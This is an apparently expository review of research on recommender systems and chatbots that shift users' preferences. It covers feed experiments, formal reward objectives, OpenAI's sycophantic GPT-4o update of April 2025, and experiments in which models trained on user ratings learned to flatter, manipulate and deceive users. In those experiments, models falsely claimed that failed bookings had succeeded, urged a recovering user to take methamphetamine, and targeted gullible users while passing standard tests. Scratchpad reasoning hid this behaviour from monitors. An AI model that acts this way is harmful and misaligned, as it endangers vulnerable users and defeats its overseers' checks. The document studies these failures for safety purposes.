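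The method still worked well when its choice rule was moderately wrong. But Carroll and colleagues designed the environment so that a long-horizon recommender would benefit from shifting preferences, and they acknowledge that not every real setting is like this. Real preferences may also depend on beliefs about the world, which could take far more data to model.

### When real platforms change the feed

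For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian service similar to TikTok that replaced personalised recommendations with random posts for 2 million users from February to December 2023. Another 6 million users kept the usual algorithm, which recommends posts to maximise the time people spend on the service. The analysis covers 231,814 active users of the Hindi version.

Over a month, users with random feeds spent 35% less time on the platform and saw 27% fewer toxic posts. Kalra focuses on toxic posts that attack India's Muslim minority. Users shared only 20% fewer toxic posts, because they became 18% more likely to share the ones they saw. Surveys after the experiment found no difference in political attitudes between the groups, and were precise enough to rule out a change of five percentage points. Kalra concludes that people's behaviour mostly reflects tastes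 they already had.

Users who had seen the most toxic posts before the feed changed viewed 23% fewer posts overall, were more likely to leave, and reported spending more time on other platforms. Changing the feed therefore had a much larger effect on who used the service than on what users believed. Users who had previously seen very few toxic posts saw 13 a month instead of 10 but didn't share more of them.

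But turning off an algorithm can't show whether it had already shaped its users. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) therefore tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed.

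Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, people who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no significant effect on these views. Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarization (hostility between supporters of opposing parties).

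The accounts people follow may explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and political activists and far fewer from news organisations. Of the people who switched to it, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that if both groups had used the chronological feed afterwards, those who had tried the algorithm would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) raises the same problem with earlier experiments, because temporarily demoting posts from like-minded people doesn't undo a network that past recommendations helped to build.

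This is the best evidence here that a feed can have lasting effects on its users, but it is indirect. Gauthier and colleagues inferred persistence from the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off, rather than returning people to their old feed and surveying them again. The difference may instead arise because people who choose a chronological feed react differently, although the result held after adjustments for age, education and other recorded characteristics.

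Researchers can also rearrange a feed without the platform's help, using a browser extension that intercepts posts before the user sees them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this for 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The experiment lasted ten days, including a three-day baseline at the start. According to the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), people who saw fewer hostile or antidemocratic posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers measured this in a survey the day after the experiment and did not follow up later. Changes in anger and sadness appeared in surveys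 inside the feed but not in the one afterwards.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. For about six months around the same election, a browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings or left the feed unchanged. One ranking promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning and demoted insults and outrage, while another added articles from reliable news sources. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between users' feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They were surveyed while the extension was still running, so the results show that a small effect can continue during months of treatment, but not that it lasts after treatment ends.

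Even when a change in behaviour outlasts an intervention, users' tastes may not have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with a temporary content-moderation campaign on a large platform. The recommender learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and changed the mix of categories in their feeds. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. Some of the lasting change was therefore in the recommender, though an analyst who looked only at clicks could mistake it for a change in the users.

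### Influence without a tested incentive

These experiments show that feeds influence people. The effects on attitudes are mostly small, while the effects on usage and on which accounts people follow are sometimes larger. None of the experiments tested whether a recommender gains from changing its users. A recommender has an incentive to change its users only if the change itself raises its score, for example by making their later clicks more frequent or easier to predict.

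On X, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations in the same group whose views became more conservative. The political shift may have been a side effect that contributed nothing to this increase. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so people may have used X more because the posts were more entertaining.

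A platform's objective is also hard to infer from its feed. If X ranked posts in the way that maximised time on the site, any other ranking should have reduced that time. Stray and colleagues found that their alternative rankings increased it by an average of 0.32 minutes a day, although they reduced time on Facebook and Reddit. X may have been optimising something else, or its algorithm may have missed a better ranking. The extension covered only desktop browsers, so the effect on phones could differ.

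*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to the question because it varied what the ranking rewarded. In a controlled experiment, rewarding engagement and personalizing the rankings together increased polarization and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. This is evidence that the choice of objective matters. But a ranking can have this effect just by promoting whatever gets clicks, without any algorithm learning that a more extreme audience yields more reward.

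To test this directly, a platform could randomly assign users to two recommenders trained on the same measure of engagement, and then compare how far the users' interests drift. One recommender would be myopic, with credit only for the next click, and the other would get credit for clicks over several months. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube and Meta have already worked on training recommenders with reinforcement learning, so the largest platforms could probably run such a test. Engineers would have to avoid trying several versions of the myopic recommender and keeping the one with the best results after a few months, because that would add the same kind of outer loop that made myopic learners fail Krueger and colleagues' tests.

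## An assistant that can change what its user wants

Even if a platform ran this test and found that its recommender gains by changing people's interests, it would still have to decide which changes to prevent. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with Alice, who has health problems. She tells her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget those instructions and help her order fast food. Whatever the assistant does next, it will go against one of her requests.

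Now suppose the assistant helped to change Alice's mind. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feels fine about it. The assistant has done well by her final preferences, which it helped to shape, but the Alice who gave the first instruction might be horrified.

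### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The usual model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has only one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of cognitive states to make a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and covers everything about a person that affects their ratings, including beliefs and mood as well as preferences. The transition function, which gives the chance of each next state, now covers the person as well as the world:

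T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

A person in one cognitive state can also rate what the system should do when they are in another. Alice's first instruction was such a rating, because it covered a time when she would want fast food.

Their main example is Bob, whose recommender can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and a step without one turns him back. He rates the two actions as follows:

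| | Do nothing | Show a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Bob originally | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Recommenders usually collect clicks or ratings as they happen, so Bob's view at each step determines the score for that step. Carroll and colleagues call the total real-time reward:

Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The best policy depends on the horizon:

| Horizon | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
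|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Compared with doing nothing, the system loses 110 points on the first conspiracy theory and gains 90 on each later one. Converting Bob is therefore the best policy over three or more steps. Ten steps of it would score −1,000 by his original preferences.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two cognitive states, no randomness and a change that can't be reversed. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then real-time reward favours the change over any long enough horizon, because any loss of reward from making the change happens once while the gain continues.

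Accepting this result and saying that Bob is better off as a happy conspiracy theorist assumes that 100 points from the new Bob can make up for −100 from the old one. Philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense. Nor does it help to say that the old Bob should have given a rating far below −100 if he really objected, because the new Bob could then raise his own ratings in reply, and the two would keep escalating without end.

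Real-time reward can even favour influence that every version of a person opposes. For example, someone might at first rate inaction at 5 and influence at 0, then rate them at 25 and 20 once the system has influenced them. Both before and after, they would rather the system did nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, but influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The child who asked its mother had the same problem, since it gave up reward under both of its possible goals.

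Adding Bob's views to the state of an ordinary decision process doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the single reward function still has to score each step according to some version of his views. The natural choice is the views he holds at that step, which gives real-time reward again.

### Keeping score by the original preferences

The obvious fix is to learn Bob's preferences at the start and use them throughout. Carroll and colleagues call this objective "initial reward", and Everitt and colleagues proposed the same fix for their post recommender. With this objective, the system leaves Bob's original preferences alone.

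But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one. If he loses interest, it will convert him back against his current wishes. Periodically relearning his preferences may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a new user, Charlie, while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging these patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

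Under initial reward, an assistant can also push people away from the preferences it is scored on. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. An assistant scored by his initial preferences will get him to become a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates every further step at −10. The assistant still earns a high score because it is scored by the ambition he used to have. Since the −10 could be any number, initial reward can be arbitrarily bad for the person Derek becomes.

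An assistant maximizing real-time reward would have left Derek alone, though it would convert Bob. We might also doubt that pushing Derek is wrong, because many people sincerely choose a vocation over happiness. Carroll and colleagues call it undesirable but say that readers may disagree with their verdicts.

### How far ahead the system looks

Bob is safe at a horizon of two steps but not three, yet a shorter horizon may not always be safer. Carroll and colleagues find that the horizon matters in three ways. A longer horizon lets training discover influence that takes many steps to carry out. It also allows more time for the gains from influence to outweigh an initial loss in score, as with Bob. But it can also make influence less attractive by including later harm in the score.

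One of the paper's constructed cases shows all three effects. Doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. The person's preferences can't change until the second step.

| Horizon | Is influence the best policy? | Example totals, influence against inaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | it isn't possible yet | – |
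| 2 to 5 steps | no | 4 against 5 at five steps |
| 6 to 15 steps | yes | 10 against 6 at six steps |
| 16 steps or more | no | 15 against 16 at sixteen steps |

Clickbait is a form of influence that benefits only a short-sighted system. A misleading headline earns more reward now, but the user becomes disillusioned and gives lower rewards later. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a recommender that looks one step ahead serves clickbait to anyone who still trusts it, while one that looks at least two steps ahead at every choice serves ordinary news. However, if a recommender plans for a fixed number of steps, it may serve clickbait on the last one.

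YouTube tried optimizing its recommendations over longer horizons, partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues describe the test as successful. But they warn that the same change could let a recommender learn to make people addicted, a strategy that takes longer to carry out and to produce reward. Lengthening the horizon to remove one kind of influence may therefore introduce another.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube chose videos by how much they would add to a user's watch time over a whole session. Each decision concerned only the next video, but its predicted value depended on the videos the system would recommend afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly deploying such a system and retraining it on the results amounts to reinforcement learning over the whole session, if the predictions are accurate enough. Real recommenders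 also filter and reorder their choices, so nobody knows how closely they follow this pattern.

### Eight objectives compared

If no horizon is safe, a better objective might make the system safe. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Several refer to an inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing, and to a person's natural preferences, which are those the person would develop under that policy.

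| Objective | What it optimises | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | each step, by the person's preferences at that step | converts Bob if the horizon is three steps or more |
| Final reward | every step, by the preferences the person ends up with | converts Bob even if the horizon is one step |
| Initial reward | every step, by the preferences the person starts with | locks in a bad start, and makes Derek a poet |
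| Natural-shifts reward | each step, by the person's natural preferences at that step | makes Derek a poet, and gives no credit for improving on natural preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's preferences on their natural course | rules out all helpful influence, and often leaves little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | the next step only, by current preferences | serves clickbait, and keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he already is one |
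| Privileged reward | every step, by one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | requires the designers to know which set is correct, and can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | a policy that no possible version of the person considers worse than inaction | often permits only inaction |

Final reward is the most open to abuse, because it counts only the preferences the person ends up with. If the system converts Bob in a single step, the new Bob rates that step at 100, whereas the old Bob rates doing nothing at 10.

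Final reward is also fairly close to how developers train chatbots. A rater usually judges an answer after reading all of it, by which time the answer may have changed the rater's mind. This training resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, and myopic reward if each answer does. Carroll and colleagues stress that these comparisons are simplified. For instance, raters often judge conversations they took no part in.

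An ambitious form of privileged reward would use the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought faster, an idea the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Nobody can put people in that condition and ask what they prefer, so these preferences can serve only as a goal, not as a training signal.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids having to choose among a person's preferences. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward expected from policy π when R_θ rates every step. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

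EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

ParetoUD picks a policy that meets this condition, and no other policy that meets it is better under one θ and at least as good under all the rest. Unlike real-time reward, ParetoUD never adds the ratings of one version of a person to those of another.

It does allow some influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The system is therefore allowed to encourage either career. The different versions of Bob do not agree in this way. Showing him any conspiracy theory loses 110 points by his original preferences, so the system is never allowed to show him one.

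The condition is strict because Θ contains every version of the person that the system could bring about, including versions it never will. Suppose a tutoring program could turn a pupil against mathematics so thoroughly that they would consider every lesson worse than none. Giving any lesson would then violate the condition, even if the program only ever taught well. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction may often be the only policy that meets the condition, and suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all. That advice is sensible for a conspiracy recommender but too strict for a tutoring program.

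### Ignoring reward that comes through the user

Another approach, Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives, trains an agent so that it has nothing to gain from changing delicate parts of the world. The method divides the world into a delicate part, Z, and the rest, S. A part is delicate if it's hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, as a user's preferences are. The score for an action a is the return the agent would get if a had its usual effects on S while Z developed as it would have under a default action.

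The paper's simplest example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and gets the 10 points. In the path-specific version, the person's position is delicate, so the agent values the short route as if the person were still standing there. The short route is then worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one.

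If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will use the short way, even if it caused the fall by accident. In one test, the agent acted at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person in unintentionally and then used the short way. Farquhar and colleagues think such flexibility is often desirable. An agent that ignored all changes in its users would keep recommending nursery rhymes to a teenager.

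The designers need to estimate how Z would have changed by default. They can simulate a policy they trust, assume a rule for how people's preferences usually drift, or hold preferences fixed at their current value. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't measure the quantity the method needs, because it describes a world in which the agent acted but had no effect on the user. A simulator can calculate it, but estimating it in real settings requires further assumptions.

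Farquhar and colleagues tested all three estimates on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating readers' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate. In 100 runs, each estimate reduced the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Loyalty drifted as before, which Farquhar and colleagues intended. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had proposed, reduced the drift in interests at first but eventually increased it.

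The method slowed the drift but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations change these simulated readers as a side effect, and accurate ones change them faster.

Derek's case shows how serious a side effect can be. Carroll and colleagues place path-specific objectives closest to natural-shifts reward, which scores an assistant by the preferences Derek would have if nobody intervened. He would keep his ambition to write, so the assistant scores higher by making him a poet. Doing so also causes his later change of heart, although the assistant isn't rewarded for that change.

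Whether this assistant has an incentive to influence Derek depends on the definition. In Farquhar and colleagues' causal diagrams, the assistant has no such incentive, because changing his preferences is not a means to reward. Carroll and colleagues say that an incentive for influence exists whenever every optimal policy makes a person's preferences develop differently than they would under inaction, whatever the reason. The narrower definition is more useful for finding out what training rewards, and the broader one for predicting what will happen to Derek.

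### Which influence is welcome

Most of these proposals compare the system with inaction, but it isn't always clear what inaction would be. A feed has to show something, so it has no obvious equivalent of a robot standing still. Researchers have compared feeds with posts in date order, random posts, other recommenders and no platform at all. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, the users' disillusionment would count as natural.

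People also use some systems because they want to change. A student hopes a good tutor will make the subject more interesting, and a patient may go to therapy to stop wanting something harmful. A rule against all influence would defeat the purpose of both.

Carroll and colleagues use another example to show why a formula can't easily separate these cases from Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates this at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she rates them at 100 and −100. Bob's numbers are the same, and the nudge changes her cognitive state just as a conspiracy theory changes his. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on these numbers can do both. Carroll and colleagues concede that a fuller description might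 distinguish the cases, but they doubt that designers could supply one for every situation a general assistant will meet.

Philosophers have faced a similar question about government nudges. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggest that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it made them better off. Converting Bob passes that test. Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, so he requires people to approve both before and after. ParetoUD extends this idea to long sequences of actions. But Pettigrew asks for an overall judgement, which gives some weight to what people value at other times, so Diana might hate the nudge when she is tired and still approve of it.

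Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that causal methods, including path-specific objectives, can't separate welcome changes in a user's preferences from unwelcome ones. That requires knowing people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. One of the two authors, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and would presumably be grateful to a recipe recommender that brought this about. People also care how their preferences change. They generally like developing through their own choices and dislike being manipulated by others.

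A recommender that could predict its effects might therefore ask permission before changing a user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see. Ashton and Franklin recognise that the recommender could get around this by first changing users' meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences, and then getting permission for everything else. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones, but leave open how hard they would be to shift. Carroll and colleagues' model can't express meta-preferences directly, and they suggest extending it so that people can rate changes from one reward function to another, which Bob and Diana might rate differently.

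*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in its user's moral preferences but may ignore other changes. Later decisions should count if they differ from earlier ones because the user has thought the matter through. If the user has instead stopped considering all the information, the earlier decisions may be a better guide. To distinguish these cases, the system has to know why the user's decisions changed, which a record of choices may not show.

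Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply directly to Carroll and colleagues. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and consider ParetoUD so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing. Their alternative is to maximise an estimate of the person's well-being within five limits:

- The system should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
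- The person should endorse the whole course of events when looking back on it.
- The system should not shift preferences too far or too fast compared with a baseline.
- It should not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The limit on false beliefs could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories would usually make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise needn't affect the accuracy of Diana's. Looking back wouldn't protect Bob, who is happy with what he has become, but it might protect Derek. So each limit can cover some cases that another misses, which none of the eight objectives can do alone.

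The limit on shifting preferences has a gap of its own. It restricts the total distance between average preferences under the system's policy, π, and under the baseline policy, π₀:

Σₜ d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]) ≤ B

Suppose a recommender is equally likely to push a moderate user to either political extreme. If θ is a position on a scale, its average doesn't move, so the formula gives zero influence. An unriggable learning rule also allows this, since it rules out shifts on average but not in individual cases. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count it as influence, because it compares the full range of possible outcomes.

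Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a starting point and report no experiments. They leave open how to measure each quantity, how strict the limits should be and which baseline to use. They suggest that it might be better to compare an educational system with a human tutor than with no intervention. They also acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, who may need help to change what they want.

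## Chatbots trained on their users' thumbs-ups

Developers train real chatbots, like Alice's imaginary assistant, on whether users liked their answers. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly this way, then withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

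### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

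During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

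A new signal can do this without any change to the old one. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, the candid answer wins. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI's post gives no weights.)

The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment is that these changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may have made the model sycophantic only in combination. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. So we can't tell from this episode what the thumbs signal would have done alone.

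### Tests that measured the same approval

Before OpenAI released the update, the new model did well on standard tests of its abilities and behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

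The only warning came from expert testers who talked to the model before launch. Some said it felt slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh a few subjective impressions against good test results. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test measured thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, which answers users preferred side by side, and how much they used the product, so it was not an independent check on the training. If flattery earns thumbs-ups, training on thumbs-ups produces flattery, and a test that counts thumbs-ups records an improvement. Such a test can detect a model that users dislike, but not one that they like for bad reasons. The testers were few and their impressions were vague, but they were judging the model against OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy,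 so they could judge it poor even when users rated it highly.

Removing the thumbs signal from training wouldn't completely solve this problem, because releasing whichever version users like best also selects for approval. This selection acts like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

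### How much sycophancy was there already

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found that most sycophancy appears before models are trained on human preferences, the stage researchers often blame for it. They studied OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, three open models whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. A base model first learns to predict text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, and preference training teaches it to favour the better of two answers.

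They measured three kinds of sycophancy: how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, how often it agrees with an opinion the user has stated, and how often it validates or avoids challenging someone who asks for personal advice. Averaged over the three models, the scores were:

| | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
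| Abandons a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with a stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Indulges someone seeking advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increase after instruction tuning came during a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. The rate at which OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in that stage.

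Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the behaviour in the training data. In each model they found a pattern of internal activity that increased sycophancy when strengthened and reduced it when weakened, then measured how strongly each dataset activated this pattern. For all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets came from instruction tuning. They caution that this only suggests a cause.

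These results concern published sets of preferred and rejected answers, not ratings from a product's own users. They also explain a model's initial sycophancy, whereas the April update made an existing product noticeably more sycophantic. The initial level still matters, because a reward for agreement reinforces more of a model's answers when the model already agrees with its users most of the time.

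### Training a model on simulated ratings

To see what user ratings do by themselves, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a controlled experiment. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The model talks to simulated users in thousands of different situations.
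2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates the answers from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-ups, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs.
4. Training makes the answers in the first group more likely and those in the second group less likely.

There were four settings, divided into 28 sub-environments on topics such as gambling or hotel reservations. In each setting, the simulated users rewarded something that a good assistant shouldn't aim for:

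| Setting | Sub-environments | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | approval of a harmful urge | to encourage drug use, violence and theft |
| Booking | 4 | no mention that the booking tool had failed | to claim that it had made the booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | 8 | a good experience after trying something risky | to leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
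| Politics | 4 | agreement | to endorse even the most extreme views |

Before training, the model already tended to agree with users about politics, but it rarely did anything harmful except in some of its answers in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and kept getting more extreme. In the worst sub-environments, it eventually occurred in 100% of conversations with users who rewarded it. In one therapy conversation, a user called Pedro had gone three days without methamphetamine and was afraid he would lose his job because he was exhausted. The trained model told him to take a small dose to get through the week.

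Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model also learned harmful behaviour. A different training method, which trained Llama only on the best-rated conversations, gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

In the main experiments, chatbots learned harmful behavior from conversations of only one or two exchanges, because users rewarded the harmful answers almost at once. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten exchanges, but training became unstable and the harm didn't increase significantly. They think better methods for training over long conversations would make manipulation more effective, but they didn't test this.

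They also asked trained models to reason in a private scratchpad before answering. The models occasionally wrote openly about exploiting a user's weakness, but they usually argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one case, described in a blog post with the same title as the paper, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model concluded that the doctors were wrong. The models had never used the scratchpad in training, but training had still changed their reasoning to fit the rewarded answers. A monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent could therefore miss most of this behaviour.

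### Finding the users who reward harm

Not everyone in therapy wants approval for a harmful urge, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users gave good ratings when the model endorsed their urges, and the rest did so when it gave honest support. The model could see a short profile of each user, like the notes a chatbot with memory keeps. The profiles described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

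Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and treated everyone else normally. For example, the researchers gave it two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. Only his character traits differed. The model encouraged the independent Mateo to explore the causes of his anger. It told the susceptible one that his family and staff were to blame and that he needed to assert his dominance.

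Suppose, as an invented example, that susceptible users rate approval 9 and honest advice 4, while everyone else rates approval 3 and honest advice 8. A chatbot then gets the highest ratings by giving approval to susceptible users and honest advice to everyone else.

| Policy | Average rating with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 7.92 |
| Approves of everything | 3.12 |
| Approves only when the user is susceptible | 8.02 |

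Targeting gets the highest score by only 0.1 points, so a company that tracked the average rating would hardly notice the change and might welcome it.

Training picked up even this small gain, and the share of susceptible users made almost no difference to how the model treated them. According to the blog post, the number of examples matters rather than the percentage. A language model can learn to talk about Paris even if Paris makes up far less than 5% of its training data. A popular chatbot could supply the examples. OpenAI wrote in its first post about the April update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and 2% of that is 10 million.

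The model didn't need profiles that mentioned gullibility to target susceptible users. In one variant, half of the users were susceptible, and their profiles indicated this only through a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The model learned to target users even faster than before. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful. In another variant, users had no profiles and their opening messages were identical, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

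Using paid raters is safer in this respect, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. It can exploit weaknesses that raters share but can't adapt to those of one person. Memory and personalisation remove that protection when the user is the rater.

### Why standard tests missed the targeting

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first checks how much a user's suggestion affects the model's accuracy on quiz questions. The second checks whether the model praises a piece of work more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. In the third, the model completes unfinished sentences, and software checks the results for toxic language. Lower scores are better:

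| Model | Quiz answers | Praise | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original. Nothing in the test questions suggested a susceptible user, so it had no cue to misbehave. In effect, it had an unintended backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

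OpenAI's A/B test failed for a different reason. It counted flattery as success. The standard tests count sycophancy and toxicity as failures, but they didn't include the users with whom the model misbehaved. That omission should be easier to fix. A reader of the blog post suggested running the tests with each user's stored profile. The reply was that this would be affordable and would probably catch some of the harm, but not all.

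OpenAI's new sycophancy tests may have the same gap. They should catch another update that flatters everyone, as the April one did, but they could miss a model that flatters only a small group.

### Adding safety data and filtering the conversations

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep the benefits of user ratings without the harm. They first mixed ordinary safety data (examples of harmless and harmful answers) into the training set. This barely reduced the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples, but it improved scores on the standard tests (last row of the table above). A developer who relied on those tests would conclude that the model had become safer than the original, although it still encouraged susceptible users to harm themselves.

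They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried several versions, including a general instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, a five-point scale, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

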